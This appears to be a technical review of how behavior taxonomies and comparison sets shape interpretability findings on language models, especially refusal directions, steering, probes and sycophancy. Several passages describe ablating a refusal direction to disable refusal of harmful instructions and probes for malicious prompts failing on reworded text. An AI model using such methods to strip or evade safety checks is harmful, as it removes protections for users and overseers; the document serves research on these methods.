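# How the choice of behavior taxonomy shapes what interpretability and evaluation studies find

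## What a behavior taxonomy is and how a study uses one

A behavior taxonomy is a list of categories into which researchers sort what an AI model does or what people ask it to do. Common categories include kinds of refusal, types of harm and personality traits. Most of this research concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some researchers score only what a model writes, for instance how often it gives dangerous advice on each of a dozen topics. Interpretability researchers also look inside the model for structure that matches the categories. Both groups describe their findings in terms of the list's categories, so a different list can lead to a different finding about the same model.

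For example, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied refusals in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* by sending the same 200 harmful prompts to 16 language models and labeling the replies in several ways. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 2026.

| | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, out of 200 prompts | 157 | 159 |
| Refusals that give no reason | 145 | 12 |
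| Refusals on ethical grounds | 12 | 142 |
| Share refused, indiscriminate weapons | 100% | 50% |
| Share refused, defamation | 42% | 91% |

A researcher who sorts the replies into refused and answered will find two models that behave almost alike. Sorting the refusals by the reason they give leads to the opposite conclusion: GPT-4o mostly declined without explanation, while Sonnet 4.6 mostly objected to the request itself. By topic, each model is the stricter one somewhere. (The topic figures rest on ten weapons prompts and 13 defamation prompts, so a few replies move them a lot.)

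Even the number of refusals a study reports depends on what its taxonomy counts as a refusal. Some providers run a filter that blocks a request before the model can answer, and Li and colleagues left such blocks out of their taxonomy. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had 19 of them, and counting them as refusals would raise its refusal rate from 55% to 64.5%.

### Inputs, outputs and presumed causes

A researcher can label the topic of a request from the input alone, but needs the model's output to label whether it refused. In *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024), von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues build this difference into their definitions. One labeling function takes the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the model's reply, and returns zero or more refusal categories. Another function works without the reply, so it can only predict which kind of refusal should occur. That prediction requires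 a view on what a model ought to refuse, which, they point out, varies with culture, law and personal conviction.

Output labels need their own rules. For example, a model may say it refuses and then give the user what they wanted. Li and colleagues count such a reply as an answer because they classify replies by what they give the user.

A taxonomy may also sort behaviors by presumed cause, for which the evidence is less direct. A refusal that cites ethics does not establish that anything like an ethical judgment produced it, because the cited reason is also part of the output. The same problem arises with sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with or flatter the user too much. Suppose one user claims that 18 − 12 is 6, another claims that it is 5, and the model agrees with both. Both replies express agreement, but Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One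 Thing*, label agreement with the true claim genuine and agreement with the false one sycophantic. To rule out ignorance, they use only questions that the model answers correctly when nobody has suggested an answer. If the model then repeats a user's mistake, the user's claim presumably changed its answer. The label is an inference, and its reliability depends on that check.

### The steps of a typical study

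Most studies follow similar steps, and the taxonomy affects all of them. Researchers begin by choosing categories, which means deciding what to sort and how finely to divide it (the taxonomy's grain). Among the lists of harmful requests that von Recum and colleagues survey, HarmBench has seven main subject categories and SALAD-Bench has 66 at its finest level.

Researchers then collect prompts for each category. Interpretability studies usually also need a comparison set of examples without the behavior. Li and colleagues drew their prompts from existing collections and ran them through Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier with 14 hazard categories. They kept only prompts that the classifier flagged as unsafe, which removed 87 of the 440 in one collection. When the classifier assigned several categories to a prompt, they kept only the one with the highest confidence score. These choices are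 sensible, but they removed some evidence about how the categories overlap before any model was tested on the prompts.

Then the researchers run the model and record what happens. If they study outputs, a person or another model labels each reply, and the labels depend on rules for unclear cases. When a refusal gave two reasons, Li and colleagues counted the one closest to the words of refusal. Their automatic judge, GPT-5.5, matched human coders on the reason in 72 of 77 refusals. Finer categories were harder to label. Human coders found 20 refusals that urged the user toward a morally better course of action, but a second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, labeled only six of them that way and the other 14 as offering or providing an alternative.

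If the researchers study the inside of the model, they record its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has its own list of activations, often thousands of numbers long. A neuron is a single computing unit in a layer, and its activation is one number. A whole list can be treated as a vector, a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers. The same prompt yields a different vector at each layer and token, so the researchers also have to choose which layers and tokens to examine.

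From these records they compute a result. For outputs this is typically a failure rate per category. For neurons it is a score of how much more strongly a neuron responds to one category than to the others on the list. For vectors it is often a direction, meaning a vector in activation space along which some property appears to vary. The simplest recipe is the difference in means:

direction = average activation with the behavior − average activation of the comparison set

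Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the directions are identical, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. A common alternative to subtracting averages is a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to detect a property. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) gives linear and logistic regression as typical forms.

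Unlike these methods, which all need labels, a sparse autoencoder is trained without them. It is a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a large dictionary. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues explain in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that the method is motivated by the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network can represent more properties than it has dimensions, provided that only a few are active at a time. Single neurons would then respond to several unrelated things, which the dictionary tries to separate. Someone still introduces categories when they read the examples that activate a feature and name it. Researchers also choose the number of entries in the dictionary, which affects what the features look like.

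Researchers then need to test the result. For a probe or a direction, they usually measure AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A high AUC shows that the property can be read from the activations, but Sharkey and colleagues warn that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output.

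Interventions address that gap. Steering adds a direction to a model's activations to see how its behavior changes. For an activation *h* and a direction *w*, the model continues from *h* + α*w*, where the number α sets the strength. Ablation removes a direction, feature or unit to see what depends on it. For a direction *r* of length 1, this subtracts the part of the activation that lies along *r*, leaving *h* − (*h*·*r*)*r*. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), such interventions test whether something is necessary, sufficient or causally relevant for a behavior on a specified distribution of inputs. That distribution usually comes from the study's taxonomy.

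Finally, the researchers name what they found, usually after the category they started with. A vector computed from refused prompts, for example, is called "the refusal direction". Such names can mislead. Sharkey and colleagues describe an experiment in which human annotators interpreted the same directions inside BERT, an older language model, very differently depending on which dataset the examples came from.

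### Three kinds of finding

Interpretability studies of this type tend to end in one of three conclusions. One is that the model has a specialist unit, a neuron or other component that appears to serve one category and no other on the list. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) traces this idea to the theory of local coding in neuroscience, whose best-known example is a brain cell that responds to pictures of Jennifer Aniston. The usual evidence is selectivity, a strong response to one category and little response to the others. Better evidence also includes an ablation that damages behavior in that category but not in the others. The conclusion applies only to the categories on the list, because a neuron that looks perfectly selective among five categories may respond just as strongly to a sixth that nobody included.

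A clean direction is a single vector that accounts for a category. Researchers usually support the claim that a direction is clean by showing that it has a high AUC on held-out examples and that steering with it raises or lowers the behavior. Vennemeyer and colleagues also require selectivity, meaning that steering toward sycophantic agreement should leave genuine agreement and praise roughly unchanged. This is a stronger test than showing that the target behavior changes, but it covers only the neighboring behaviors that the researchers measured.

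In a distributed code, each category is represented across many components, and each component helps represent several categories. The evidence for such a code is partly negative, since no single component stands out and removing one has little effect. The positive evidence is that the same components respond to several categories, in different combinations.

These conclusions are more compatible than they seem. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, so a representation that looks distributed when researchers examine individual neurons can be a single direction when they examine vectors. The answer can also vary between layers of the same model. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes evidence that early layers represent many features through combinations of neurons, while middle layers seem to have dedicated neurons for some higher-level features.

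### Categories chosen in advance and categories drawn from data

Researchers choose a top-down taxonomy before looking at the data or the model, and form a bottom-up one by grouping outputs, transcripts or internal activity. Sharkey and colleagues make a similar distinction between two styles of interpretability. Researchers either propose concepts and look for the components that correspond to them, or break the network into components and then try to work out what each does. The top-down style is limited because a probe can only find concepts someone was already looking for.

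Data constrain the categories in a bottom-up taxonomy, but researchers still have to choose what counts as the same category and how fine the categories should be. Li, Kang and De Bie (2025) faced these choices outside AI behavior, in *Building Data-Driven Occupation Taxonomies*. They built lists of occupations directly from job postings, a process they call objective because no expert supplies a starting list. They still needed a way to tell when two postings describe the same occupation. A standard measure of text similarity did not capture this well, so they trained a classifier on the verdicts of a language model that they had asked to judge like a human-resources expert. From about 10,000 American postings, their method produced 671 occupations at its finest level, while a rival bottom-up method produced 130 from the same postings.

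Many studies of AI behavior combine categories chosen in advance with groups found in the data. In the 16-model refusal study, Li and colleagues took the 14 topics from Llama Guard 3 and defined 13 features of a refusal, such as apology, moral disapproval and the offer of an alternative. They then used multidimensional scaling, a statistical method that places similar items close together on a map, and the topics fell into five clusters. Suicide and self-harm, for example, stood apart, with refusals that showed more empathy and less disapproval than those on other topics. Li and colleagues did not choose the clusters in advance, but the clusters could only group the 14 topics, and only by differences in the 13 features. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, similarly began with eleven categories and clustered the resulting directions.

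### Structure revealed or structure created

A finer taxonomy may reveal real structure that a coarser one hides. Harmful requests and refusals mostly occur together, so a study with one category for both would find one thing, but *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports a separate direction for each. Steering along the harmfulness direction can make a model treat harmless instructions as harmful, whereas steering along the refusal direction tends to produce refusals without changing how the model assesses the request. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) finds a similar separation in a multilingual model, where the change in activations that accompanies a refusal is nearly perpendicular to the harm direction (absolute cosine similarity of at most 0.10 at every layer). Finding this separation probably required labeling inputs and outputs separately.

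A taxonomy may also make a model appear to have structure that it lacks. Subtracting the average activation for one set of prompts from the average for another almost always yields some vector, even if the model doesn't use it. The vector will be large if the two sets differ in length, tone or subject. Sharkey and colleagues note that with so many dimensions to search, a probe has a considerable risk of fitting accidental correlations. A researcher who splits one category into ten will therefore get ten directions, which will differ at least slightly even if the model treats all ten categories alike.

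Researchers can distinguish these possibilities with a transfer test, in which they train a probe or direction on one category and test it on another. If a direction computed from requests for help with crime also detects requests for hate speech, the two categories share something in the model, though it may only be a similar style of prompt. If the direction fails to detect them, the model may handle the categories differently, or the training examples may have been too narrow to capture what the categories have in common.

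## How labeled examples become a direction, and what the comparison set adds

For a set of examples *D*⁺ that show a behavior and a comparison set *D*⁻ that do not, the difference in means is

*w* = (1/|*D*⁺|) Σ *h*(*x*⁺) − (1/|*D*⁻|) Σ *h*(*x*⁻)

Here *h*(*x*) is the activation vector for example *x* at the chosen layer and token, and |*D*| is the number of examples in a set. Vennemeyer and colleagues use this method because it has no parameters to fit, and they cite a benchmark in which it steered models better than sparse autoencoders did.

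The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets have in common, and everything that differs between them on average stays in. Suppose an activation is roughly a sum of properties, where *u*ₖ is the direction of property *k* and *a*ₖ is how strongly an example has it. Then

*w* = Σₖ (average *a*ₖ in *D*⁺ − average *a*ₖ in *D*⁻) *u*ₖ

The behavior the researcher cares about is one term in this sum. Topic, length and tone can also be terms, each weighted by how much its average differs between the two sets. The result therefore depends as much on the comparison set as on the category.

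### Pooling and splitting

A small model shows how the same activations can support both a report of one direction and a report of many. Let the direction for category *i* be *d*ᵢ = *g* + *s*ᵢ, where *g* is a part that all categories share and *s*ᵢ belongs to that category alone. Let all these parts have length 1 and be perpendicular to one another. Each *d*ᵢ then has length √2, and the dot product of two different categories' directions is *g*·*g* = 1, so

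cos(*d*ᵢ, *d*ⱼ) = 1 / (√2 × √2) = 0.5

A researcher who splits refusals into categories will find directions that are 60° apart, and may well report that refusal has many directions.

Another researcher pools *n* categories of equal size before subtracting. The pooled direction is the average of the separate ones, *D* = *g* + (*s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ)/*n*. Averaging leaves *g* at full length but shrinks the specific parts, which point in different ways, to a combined length of 1/√*n*. This gives

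cos(*D*, *g*) = 1/√(1 + 1/*n*)  and  cos(*D*, *d*ᵢ) = √((1 + 1/*n*)/2)

| Categories pooled | Similarity to the shared part | Similarity to each category |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| 11 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| 44 | 0.99 | 0.72 |

With 11 categories, the pooled direction is almost identical to *g* and agrees fairly well with every category, so the second researcher can reasonably report one direction.

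An ablation would strengthen that impression. If the model's refusal depends only on *g*, removing the pooled direction from an activation equal to *g* leaves one twelfth of the *g* component, while removing a single category's direction leaves half. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports results like those of removing the pooled direction. It extracts one difference-in-means vector per chat model. Ablating that vector effectively disabled refusal on 100 harmful instructions, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. Both results would also occur in the small model, even though half of each category's direction (by squared length) is specific to that category.

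This can happen even when the shared part, *g*, is smaller than the specific parts. If each specific part is twice as long as *g*, two categories have a similarity of only 0.2, but a direction pooled over 11 categories has a similarity of 0.86 with *g*.

Real categories are rarely equal in size, and pooling gives the larger ones more weight. SorryBench, a collection of unsafe requests that Joad and colleagues draw on, has 190 prompts about crimes and torts, 150 about inappropriate topics, and 50 each for hate speech and unqualified advice. If the small model held for these four groups, a direction pooled over all 440 prompts would have a similarity of 0.88 with the crimes direction and 0.68 with the hate speech direction. The difference would come entirely from the group sizes.

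### What a shared comparison set adds

The categories in that model had something in common, but subtraction can produce the same similarity between categories that don't. Let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the average activations of two categories and *c* that of the comparison set, all of length 1 and mutually perpendicular. The two directions are *m*₁ − *c* and *m*₂ − *c*. Their dot product is *c*·*c* = 1 and each has length √2, so their similarity is again 0.5, entirely because the researcher subtracted *c* from both.

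The three averages form a triangle, and the two directions are the sides that meet at *c*. If the corners are equally far apart, those sides meet at 60° and the cosine is 0.5, wherever the triangle lies in activation space. Moving *c* changes the angle. If the two categories are 1 unit apart and the comparison set is 3 units from both, the cosine is 17/18, or about 0.94. If the comparison set lies exactly between them, the cosine is −1. So two kinds of harmful request will probably look more alike when the comparison set is something remote, such as arithmetic problems, than when it is borderline requests on similar subjects.

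One way to check for this effect is to give each category its own, unrelated comparison set. If the categories share nothing, the dot product of *m*₁ − *c*₁ and *m*₂ − *c*₂ is 0. If they do share a part *g*, so that *m*ᵢ = *g* + *s*ᵢ, the product is still *g*·*g* = 1. With every part at length 1, the four cases are:

| | Same comparison set | Unrelated comparison sets |
|---|---|---|
| Categories share nothing | 0.50 | 0 |
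| Categories share *g* | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The real similarity survives the change, though the number falls because each comparison average adds length to its direction without adding anything in common.

Studies commonly use a shared comparison set. Joad and colleagues computed eleven refusal directions, ten of them by subtracting an average over benign prompts from the same pool, taken from the WildGuardMix dataset. They correctly point out that differences between these directions must therefore come from the refused prompts. But similarities between them could come from the shared benign prompts. The cosine similarities are typically between 0.4 and 0.6, close to the 0.5 that would result if the two refused-prompt averages and the benign average were all equally far apart.

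The choice of comparison set can also change what a direction is about. Sort prompts by whether they are harmful and by whether the model refuses them. The usual "refusal direction" subtracts harmless prompts that the model answered from harmful ones that it refused, so harm and refusal change together. Joad and colleagues also subtracted answered harmless prompts from *refused* harmless prompts, which comes closer to changing refusal alone. The resulting directions were nearly perpendicular to the usual one, with an average similarity of 0.10. They conclude that the usual direction is specific to the contrast between harmful and benign prompts and is not a generic refusal axis. (Each of these directions came from only 32 prompts per side, and small samples lower similarities somewhat.)

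Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, gave each kind of refusal its own controls. They built 213 sets of four prompts, with each set sharing a topic and format. One prompt asks for something the model cannot know, such as a fictional person's phone number, and another asks for something it should not provide. The other two are controls, minimal edits of these prompts that the model can properly answer. The researchers subtracted the activations for each control from those for the matching refused prompt, then averaged the differences to get one direction for each kind of refusal. In six models, the two directions had similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were closest.

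This is better evidence for a shared part than a similarity based on one benign pool, but the two sets of controls were themselves alike, with similarities of 0.92 to 0.99 between their activations. Some of that similarity comes from the large component that most of a model's activations have in common, which the subtraction removes. The rest could still contribute to the agreement between the directions. Son and colleagues also report that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto the line midway between them, and interpret this as a sign that the component the directions share dominates. But those figures can be calculated from the similarities between the directions, and even two perpendicular directions would each have a projection of 0.71.

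Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, measured how much shared source material can add to the similarity between emotion directions in Moshi, an open speech model that listens and speaks at the same time. Each emotion's direction was its average activation minus that of neutral recordings, and the same ten people had made all the recordings. When Kuli built the two directions in each comparison from different speakers, the similarities between emotions fell by about a third, which Kuli attributes to speaker identity. The change affected both the emotional and the neutral recordings, so it does not isolate the effect of the comparison set. Both directions still subtract neutral speech, so the remaining two thirds may not all come from emotion.

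### Properties that travel with a label

Even with a separate comparison set, the direction will include any property that correlates with the label. If every refused prompt is phrased as an instruction but only 40% of the comparison prompts are, the direction will include 0.6 times the difference between instructions and other text. Similarly, if the refused prompts are longer than the comparison prompts, the direction will include the effect of length.

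Topic is the most obvious risk, because categories of refusal usually differ in topic. Joad and colleagues had a language model label the topic of every refused prompt. They found 18 topics, none of which made up more than 12% of the pool, and politics and law appeared in all eleven categories. They infer that topic alone cannot explain why the directions differ. The check is useful but incomplete, because two categories can contain the same topics in very different proportions, and the difference in means depends on those proportions.

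In a second, more direct check, they rewrote the prompts behind a direction to keep the subject but invite another kind of refusal, then rebuilt the direction and steered Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT with it. When they rewrote safety prompts as requests for things a chatbot can't do, refusals citing the model's limitations rose from 6 of 50 to 26. Rewriting other prompts as unsafe requests raised safety-style refusals less, from 26 to between 30 and 33. Two further rewritings had no measurable effect. At least in some cases, the directions evidently contain more than subject matter.

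The source dataset and phrasing of labeled examples can greatly affect how well a probe works on new data. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell malicious prompts from benign ones in seven models. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on held-out prompts from the datasets they were trained on. On malicious prompts from two other datasets, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 43%, and they labeled the rest benign. This may be because the prompts in both malicious training sets were mostly questions, while the benign training prompts, like many of the new malicious ones, were instructions.

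Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts with something innocent but keep the grammar, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these texts as harmless. After GPT-4o reworded the texts, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100% in the cases tested. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned instructional patterns and trigger words. Consistent with this, classifiers that only count words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar datasets.

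The rewording result is weaker than it looks because the probes called most unfamiliar malicious prompts benign. They might call any unfamiliar text benign, in which case they were right about the reworded prompts by accident. The models themselves labeled at least 96.5% of malicious prompts correctly when asked directly, so the probes' failure does not mean that the models could not tell malicious prompts from benign ones. More likely, the probes learned easier ways to separate the two classes in the labeled sets. These probes were trained classifiers, but the difference in means is no better protected against such shortcuts.

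Prompt format has a similar effect, even within one dataset. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) compares vectors for the same datasets under different formats and finds similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. Some formats included the answer in the prompt, so the activations came from a point after the model would have chosen it, while others required the model to produce the answer. One plausible reason for the low similarities is that the model performs different computations in these two cases.

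### Does the direction follow harm or instructions?

An analysis in a forum post takes the phrasing argument further. It argues that what looks like a contrast between harmful and harmless content is mostly a contrast between instructions and statements. The author took the differences between 15 pairs of phrases, such as "I can't" and "Of course", and computed the first principal component, the direction along which those differences vary most. The test material was 20 sets of four short texts in a two-by-two design:

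| | Harmful | Neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | a request for a tutorial on making a bomb | the same request about a candle |
| Statement | a sentence on how people can make bombs | the same sentence about candles |

The author measured how far each text lay along the direction in nine models, from the 82-million-parameter DistilGPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B. Partial η², the variance a factor explains as a share of that variance plus the variance no factor explains, averaged 0.638 for wording, 0.083 for content and 0.002 for their interaction. (These shares need not add up to 1.) The small effect of content often ran the wrong way, and in 77% of cases the neutral text scored higher on the refusal-phrase contrast than the harmful one. The author's explanation is that the direction measures how closely a text resembles a typical request for instructions.

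There are two reasons to discount the size of this gap. The author averaged activations over all the tokens in a text. Changing "bomb" to "candle" alters one or two words, while turning a request into a statement alters nearly all of them, so the change in phrasing was likely to shift the average more. The starting phrases also contrasted refusing with complying and had nothing to do with harm, so it is not very surprising that the direction they yield measures harmful content poorly.

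The author anticipated the second objection and computed another direction from 20 pairs of harmful and neutral texts, all phrased as instructions. Content's share was then only 0.006, while wording's was 0.613. This result probably reflects the use of principal components. As *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) explains, the first principal component of a set of differences can miss the average shift between the two classes. If every harmful text differed from its neutral partner by the same vector, the differences would not vary and the component would be undefined, but their average would equal that vector. This method is therefore prone to missing a harm component common to all 20 pairs. Averaging the 20 differences would have been a fairer test.

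The post shows that a direction can respond strongly to wording in many models, including ones without safety training, but it does not establish that language models have no direction for harm. Together, the post and Wang and colleagues' results give good reason to match phrasing between a category and its comparison set.

### Leaving the neutral set out

Contrasting the two categories with each other avoids the problem of a shared comparison set, because the direction is then *m*₁ − *m*₂ and does not depend on *c*. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, did this with harmful requests and questions about the model's own hidden instructions, both of which Gemma-2-9B-IT refuses. They first trained a linear classifier to separate each category from neutral questions, and the two classifiers' directions had a similarity of 0.25. A third classifier, trained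 only on the two refused categories, separated them perfectly in cross-validation. Along its direction, harmful requests averaged +81, questions about instructions −78, and neutral questions +3.

They say that this rules out an artifact of the shared neutral set. It does so only for the claim that the two categories differ, and with ten prompts per category, that difference could still be one of topic or phrasing. There was little reason to doubt that claim anyway, since sharing a comparison set makes equidistant categories come out more alike. The similarity of 0.25 is more doubtful, and the direct contrast doesn't test it. If the three averages were mutually perpendicular and equally long, the neutral questions would also land exactly midway between the two categories. The same happens if the categories truly share a part *g*, because (*g* + *s*₁) − (*g* + *s*₂) = *s*₁ − *s*₂. A direct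 contrast removes *g* along with *c*, so it can show what separates two categories but not what they have in common.

Comparing each category with all the others also avoids the need for a neutral set, but it biases the similarity between directions downward instead of upward. For *n* equidistant categories of equal size, any two of these one-against-the-rest directions have a similarity of −1/(*n* − 1). With three categories, that is −0.5. The similarity would be +0.5 if each category were instead compared with a neutral set as far from each category as the categories are from one another.

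### What a cosine value cannot show

A similarity of 0.5 between two categories could come from a real shared part, a shared comparison set, or both. The number isn't enough to detect confounds either. A confound present in both categories raises the similarity, and one present in only one category lowers it, just as a difference in the behavior would.

Repeating the calculation with new prompts from the same source does not remove that source's influence on the direction. Joad and colleagues drew fresh samples within each category and obtained directions with average similarities of 0.96 to 0.99. This rules out an unlucky sample as the explanation, but every sample had the same typical topics and phrasing and was compared with the same benign pool.

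A low cosine similarity is also ambiguous, because two perpendicular directions can belong to the same behavior. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) studies whether a model's written reasoning reflects what led to its answer. Two difference-in-means recipes for this behavior produced directions with a similarity of 0.80 in one model, 0.26 in another and −0.01 in a third. Vectors found by optimization were almost perpendicular to both directions but had comparable effects on behavior.

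Cosine similarity is also symmetric, so one figure per model cannot show whether a probe transfers better from one category to another than the reverse. Son and colleagues trained a probe on safety refusals and their controls, and it classified knowledge refusals and their controls with 80% to 86% accuracy. A probe trained on the knowledge set and tested on the safety set reached only 58% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%.

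The cosine between two emotions' directions is easier to interpret when compared with the cosine between two directions for the same emotion. Kuli made this comparison by building each emotion's direction twice, from separate groups of speakers. The two anger directions had a cosine of 0.65, only slightly higher than the 0.60 between anger and surprise. Sadness was much more distinct. Its two directions matched each other better than they matched any other emotion's, by a margin of 0.58, and it was the only emotion that steering reliably produced. Moshi's activations still contained information that separated the other emotions, even though their directions were nearly indistinguishable. A probe trained on the same activations told anger, happiness and surprise apart with up to 68% accuracy, twice the rate of guessing.

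## Refusal: one direction or many

The claim that refusal has a single direction comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). The paper covers 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and in each one a single vector could both suppress and induce refusal.

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" used two categories of instructions, harmful and harmless. The harmful class pooled instructions from four collections and left out requests that a model should decline for other reasons, such as questions that nobody could answer. Contrasting the average activations of the two classes gave one vector for each layer and token position, and the researchers kept the one that worked best in validation tests. The experiment could have shown that no single vector was enough, but for harmful requests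 one largely was. Because it pooled those requests and left out the others, it could not have revealed different kinds of refusal.

Arditi and colleagues call the result more of an existence proof than a careful study of how to find such a direction. They also warn that the vector might represent "harm" or "danger". One of their examples supports this reading. After they added the vector, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Their refusal score could not detect such differences because it only checks replies for phrases like "I'm sorry" or "As an AI".

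### Several directions within one category

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) kept the two categories but changed the definition of a refusal direction. Under the new definition, adding more of the direction must make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it must make the model answer harmful requests while leaving its replies to harmless ones nearly unchanged. The researchers searched for directions with these properties by numerical optimization instead of subtracting averages.

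They found whole regions of such vectors, which they call concept cones. A cone here is a set of perpendicular vectors together with every combination of them that uses no negative weights. Models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families had cones of up to five dimensions, although the effect weakened as dimensions were added, especially in smaller models. The count therefore rose from one to five with no change in the list of behaviors. (The vectors are perpendicular because the search required it, so their angles are not a finding.)

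A model with only one refusal direction can also have such a cone. Suppose a model refuses whenever the score *q*·*h* passes a threshold, where *h* is the activation and *q* is a single vector of length 1. Let *b*₁ to *b*₅ be perpendicular vectors of length 1, with

*q* = (*b*₁ + *b*₂ + *b*₃ + *b*₄ + *b*₅)/√5

Each *b*ᵢ then has a cosine of 1/√5, or 0.45, with *q*. Adding any of them, or any combination with no negative weights, raises the score. Steering with *b*₁ alone takes 2.2 times the strength needed with *q*. In this model, steering would reveal a five-dimensional cone even though the decision depends on one direction.

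Wollschläger and colleagues' ablation requirement is harder to meet. If the activation lies along *q*, removing *b*₁ lowers the score by a fifth, so it ends a refusal only if the score was close to the threshold.

Wollschläger and colleagues also looked for directions that are independent in a stronger sense than being perpendicular. Perpendicular directions can still interact because later layers transform activations nonlinearly. In their experiments, removing one refusal direction weakened a perpendicular one in later layers. They therefore define two directions as representationally independent if removing either leaves the other's cosine with the activations unchanged at every layer. They found several directions that approximately meet this standard, although each new one tended to affect refusal less than those before it. In a small Gemma model, removing more of them together had a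 larger effect.

Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal. Their results are good evidence that separate parts of an activation contribute to refusal, but weaker evidence for separate decisions to refuse. The single-score model also predicts a growing effect, since removing each *b*ᵢ takes away another fifth of the score. They note that they optimized every direction toward the same target replies, which may have limited how different the mechanisms could be. All the refused requests were harmful, so the experiment does not show whether different directions serve different kinds of refusal.

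### Eleven categories of refusal

Joad and colleagues addressed that question by computing a direction for each of eleven categories, which they took from four datasets and arranged in four groups:

| Group | Categories | Dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and content policy | general safety | WildGuardMix |
| | hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics, unqualified advice | SorryBench |
| | requests with safety concerns | CoCoNot |
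| Limits of the model | unsupported requests; "humanizing" requests, which treat it as a person | CoCoNot |
| Unclear requests | incomplete requests, indeterminate requests | CoCoNot |
| Over-refusal | safe prompts that look unsafe | XSTest |

The study used 32 refused and 32 benign prompts per direction, on Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen-7B-Chat. It reports the full table of similarities only for Gemma. They range from −0.06, between incomplete requests and over-refusal, to 0.92, between hate speech and help with crimes.

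A clustering algorithm divided the directions into two clusters instead of the researchers' four groups. One cluster contains the six safety directions and the over-refusal direction, and the other contains the four directions for unclear requests and model limits. The published similarities average 0.71 within the safety cluster, 0.64 within the other and 0.42 between the two.

Over-refusal probably falls in the safety cluster because it is mislabeled. Joad and colleagues describe the category as benign prompts that a model wrongly refuses, but their appendix puts XSTest's unsafe prompts on the refused side. The sample sizes fit the appendix, since the refused side had a pool of 128 prompts and they elsewhere count only 23 to 32 refusals of safe XSTest prompts. The direction therefore seems to contrast unsafe requests with safe lookalikes, which would make it another safety direction.

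### Category or dataset

Most of these categories are each represented by only one dataset, so a difference between categories may be a difference between datasets. For example, CoCoNot's safety direction is closer to CoCoNot's direction for indeterminate requests (0.72) than to WildGuardMix's safety direction (0.66).

The same pattern appears when each dataset's safety directions are compared with CoCoNot's four non-safety directions:

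| Source of the safety directions | Average similarity to CoCoNot's non-safety directions |
|---|---|
| CoCoNot | 0.64 |
| SorryBench | 0.48 |
| WildGuardMix | 0.24 |
| XSTest | 0.12 |

If only the category mattered, these numbers should be about the same. One possible explanation for the differences is the shared benign prompts, which came from WildGuardMix. The WildGuardMix direction therefore compares prompts from the same source, so any style specific to that dataset cancels out. The five CoCoNot directions each subtract WildGuardMix prompts from CoCoNot prompts, so they all retain whatever distinguishes the two datasets. The XSTest direction uses XSTest prompts on both sides. It shares neither a source nor a comparison set with the other directions, and it is the least similar to them. Content could also matter, for instance if CoCoNot's safety requests are vaguer than those in other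 datasets.

The source dataset clearly doesn't explain the whole pattern. CoCoNot's safety direction has similarities of 0.81 to 0.89 with the four SorryBench directions, higher than with any other CoCoNot direction. Joad and colleagues rightly cite its place in the safety cluster as a sign that the clusters do not follow the datasets. The individual similarities are less trustworthy, because differences in style between datasets could still affect them. The researchers' checks on topic don't rule this out, since two datasets can cover the same topics in different styles. A better test would take several categories from one dataset and compare each with benign prompts from the same dataset.

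### Whether a model refuses, and how

Joad and colleagues next steered each model along each of the eleven directions, using 200 test prompts. Half were harmful and half benign, and the unsteered model refused half of each kind. In 31 of the 33 combinations of model and direction, steering raised refusals to at least 85% for both kinds of prompt. Both exceptions involved the direction for incomplete requests. Along that direction, Llama refused 65% of harmful prompts and 70% of benign ones, while Qwen still refused about 50% of each. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as a single control knob for refusal.

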